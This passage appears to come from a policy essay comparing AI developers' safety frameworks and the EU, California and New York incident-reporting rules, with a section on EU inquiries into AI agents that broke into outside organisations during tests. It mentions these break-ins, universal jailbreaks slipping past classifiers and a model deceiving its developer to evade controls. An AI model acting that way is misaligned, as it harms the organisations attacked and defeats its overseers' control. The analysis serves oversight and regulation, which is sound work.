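The assessment includes monitoring under risk treatment, which covers safeguards and continuous checks of their results against thresholds fixed in advance. The median score for risk treatment was 21%, and combining the best practices would have scored 54%. A developer cannot convincingly claim that it corrects failures in time if its framework does not define which measurement would count as a failure.

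Several other weaknesses would make the claim tree described earlier harder to support. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the quantity Clymer and colleagues call T. Without a value for T, nobody can say whether an estimate of harm is too high. Companies often promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them, and used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least check a company's private records on behalf of its board.

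Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, because each company can cite the others' risk to justify its own. Anthropic's rule on finding flaws could weaken standards for much the same reason.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. A company with a well-drilled response team but a vague document would score badly. The benchmark is also demanding, because Stelling and colleagues compare a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods. The frameworks have changed since December 2025, but in the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found some without numerical thresholds or clear decision-makers. Vague wording matters more now that governments have begun to build laws around these documents.

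### What counts as an incident in law?

Three sets of rules matter most for the large developers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets out the details. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

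California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Largely the same as in California |
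| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
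| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American definitions leave out much cyber misuse. In California, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed a model step by step and caused $2 billion in damage, the developer could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The European rules would probably cover that attack as serious harm to property, regardless of who directed the model.

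Smaller crimes are likely to go unreported in all three places. The French-speaking activist who used stolen keys to break into at least 14 organisations caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage. The European rules might apply, depending on how serious a breach has to be and whether exposing people's political affiliations breaches their fundamental rights.

A jailbreak is not an incident under any of these definitions until somebody suffers the listed harm. Suppose a developer discovers that a universal jailbreak has worked for three weeks, and finds no victims. For a safety case this is one of the most important events that can happen, because it tests the claim that staff notice failures in time. As far as the incident rules go, the developer can keep it to itself. (It might not need to stay silent for long under the European code, which has a separate rule about updating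 risk assessments.)

Every deadline also depends on what the company knows. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and the code's shorter periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents began breaking in on July 11, but no deadline would have started until the company connected them to the attack on July 20. If the incident met all the definitions and all three sets of rules had been in force, the reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California.

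A company with poor monitoring can therefore comply fully while reporting very little. The law can hardly require a company to report an incident it hasn't noticed, but it can require the company to disclose how long the incident went unnoticed once it is found. Under the European code, companies are asked to report an incident's start and end dates, a root cause analysis and any related near misses. With those dates, the AI Office could work out how long each failure went unnoticed and compare companies. California asks for the date of the incident and a short description, which may be enough for the same calculation if the date is accurate.

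The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with yearly sales of €20 billion, the maximum penalty would be €600 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The California penalty would be negligible for a company of that size, so the state's law has to work mainly through publicity and the risk of being caught in a false statement.

### When a company's own promises become law

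SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so its published promises about incident response are, in principle, enforceable.

Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, whereas a court can use a company's records to check whether it kept a promise to suspend a feature within four hours of confirming a serious jailbreak.

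The law may also give companies a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, called a frontier compliance framework, alongside its main safety policy. Calvin says the framework contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Dario Amodei replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility.

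A company that expects to revise its methods every few months understandably does not want each revision to become a legal dispute. But if the document with ambitious commitments is voluntary and the enforceable one requires little, outsiders gain little from the power to enforce it. Legislators could remedy this by writing some of the requirements into law, such as a maximum time for responding to a confirmed universal jailbreak, so that companies could not avoid them by leaving them out of their documents.

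California does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent, if any, it involved third parties. The European code goes further by asking signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to give outside researchers access to their most capable models after release, including versions with few safeguards. That access would help outsiders study what a model can do, but it does not extend to the company's monitoring records, so they still could not tell how often people misuse the model.

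### The Commission's first test case

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can impose the 3% fine for breaking the rules, refusing a request for information or answering one incorrectly. METR, by contrast, sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

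The first cases are likely to concern the summer's incidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into outside organisations during testing. Citing that report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Post-deployment monitoring is therefore now part of an official inquiry, even though the incidents happened in tests.

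The European Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

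Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on a prototype that it never intended to release. On a plain reading, the exclusion was written for this kind of testing.

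According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could respond by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It could also argue that the agents were being tested in real-world conditions, which the exclusion does not cover, because they reached real companies' systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-in does not easily fit that definition. A more promising reply may be that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product, so some of the activity involved a model already on sale.

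If the exclusion applies, the Commission may have little say over tests that switch off a new model's safeguards, even though the summer's worst incidents came from such tests. The exclusion would not protect a developer whose public filters failed, because misuse by customers happens after a model has gone on sale. A narrow ruling could leave the EU able to demand evidence about classifiers and account monitoring, but not about the test environments where developers first see what an unreleased model can do.

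### Does any law require a safety case that stays up to date?

None of these laws requires the full structure of a safety case, with claims broken into smaller claims and evidence attached to each. The European code comes closest. Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that explains in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the validity boundaries that the reviewers of DeepMind's case asked for.

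Signatories must also monitor the model after release and update the report if they have reason to think its explanation no longer holds. Such reasons include one of the listed conditions being met, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. Even without such an event, signatories must normally update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

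The universal jailbreak that worked for three weeks without a known victim was not a reportable incident. But if the developer's report cited classifiers as the reason the risk was acceptable, the jailbreak would undermine that explanation, and the developer would have to revise it. The AI Office would then learn about the failure from the revision rather than from an incident report.

This still falls short of what a cyber safety case needs. The code requires the update within a reasonable time but sets no deadline in days, although some attacks take hours. The report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary, so outside researchers cannot check the full argument for mistakes. A company could also satisfy the rule with a long narrative that doesn't show which conclusion depends on which test. The software described earlier, which links claims to measurements, would make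 it much easier for an official to see which claims a failed test had undermined.

The exception for unchanged models is questionable too. A model can stay the same while attackers improve, which is the main reason for continuing a safety case. The duty to update after a significant event covers this in theory, but unlike a fixed six-monthly review, it relies on the company to recognise that the event has happened.

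California's SB 53 requires less. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and explain any material change. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of frontier models, every three months unless the developer sets another schedule. For customers' use, it must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 does not require it to disclose a later deterioration in its filters if that causes no critical safety incident. New York's amended law takes the same approach, requiring frameworks and faster incident reports.

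Proposals in the US Congress would change the position of outside reviewers more than the content of the documents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. There, they could read alerts as they arrive and watch how staff respond, which neither a published framework nor a report 15 days later allows. They would need clear rules on what they may publish, or the public would again have to rely on a conclusion without seeing the evidence.
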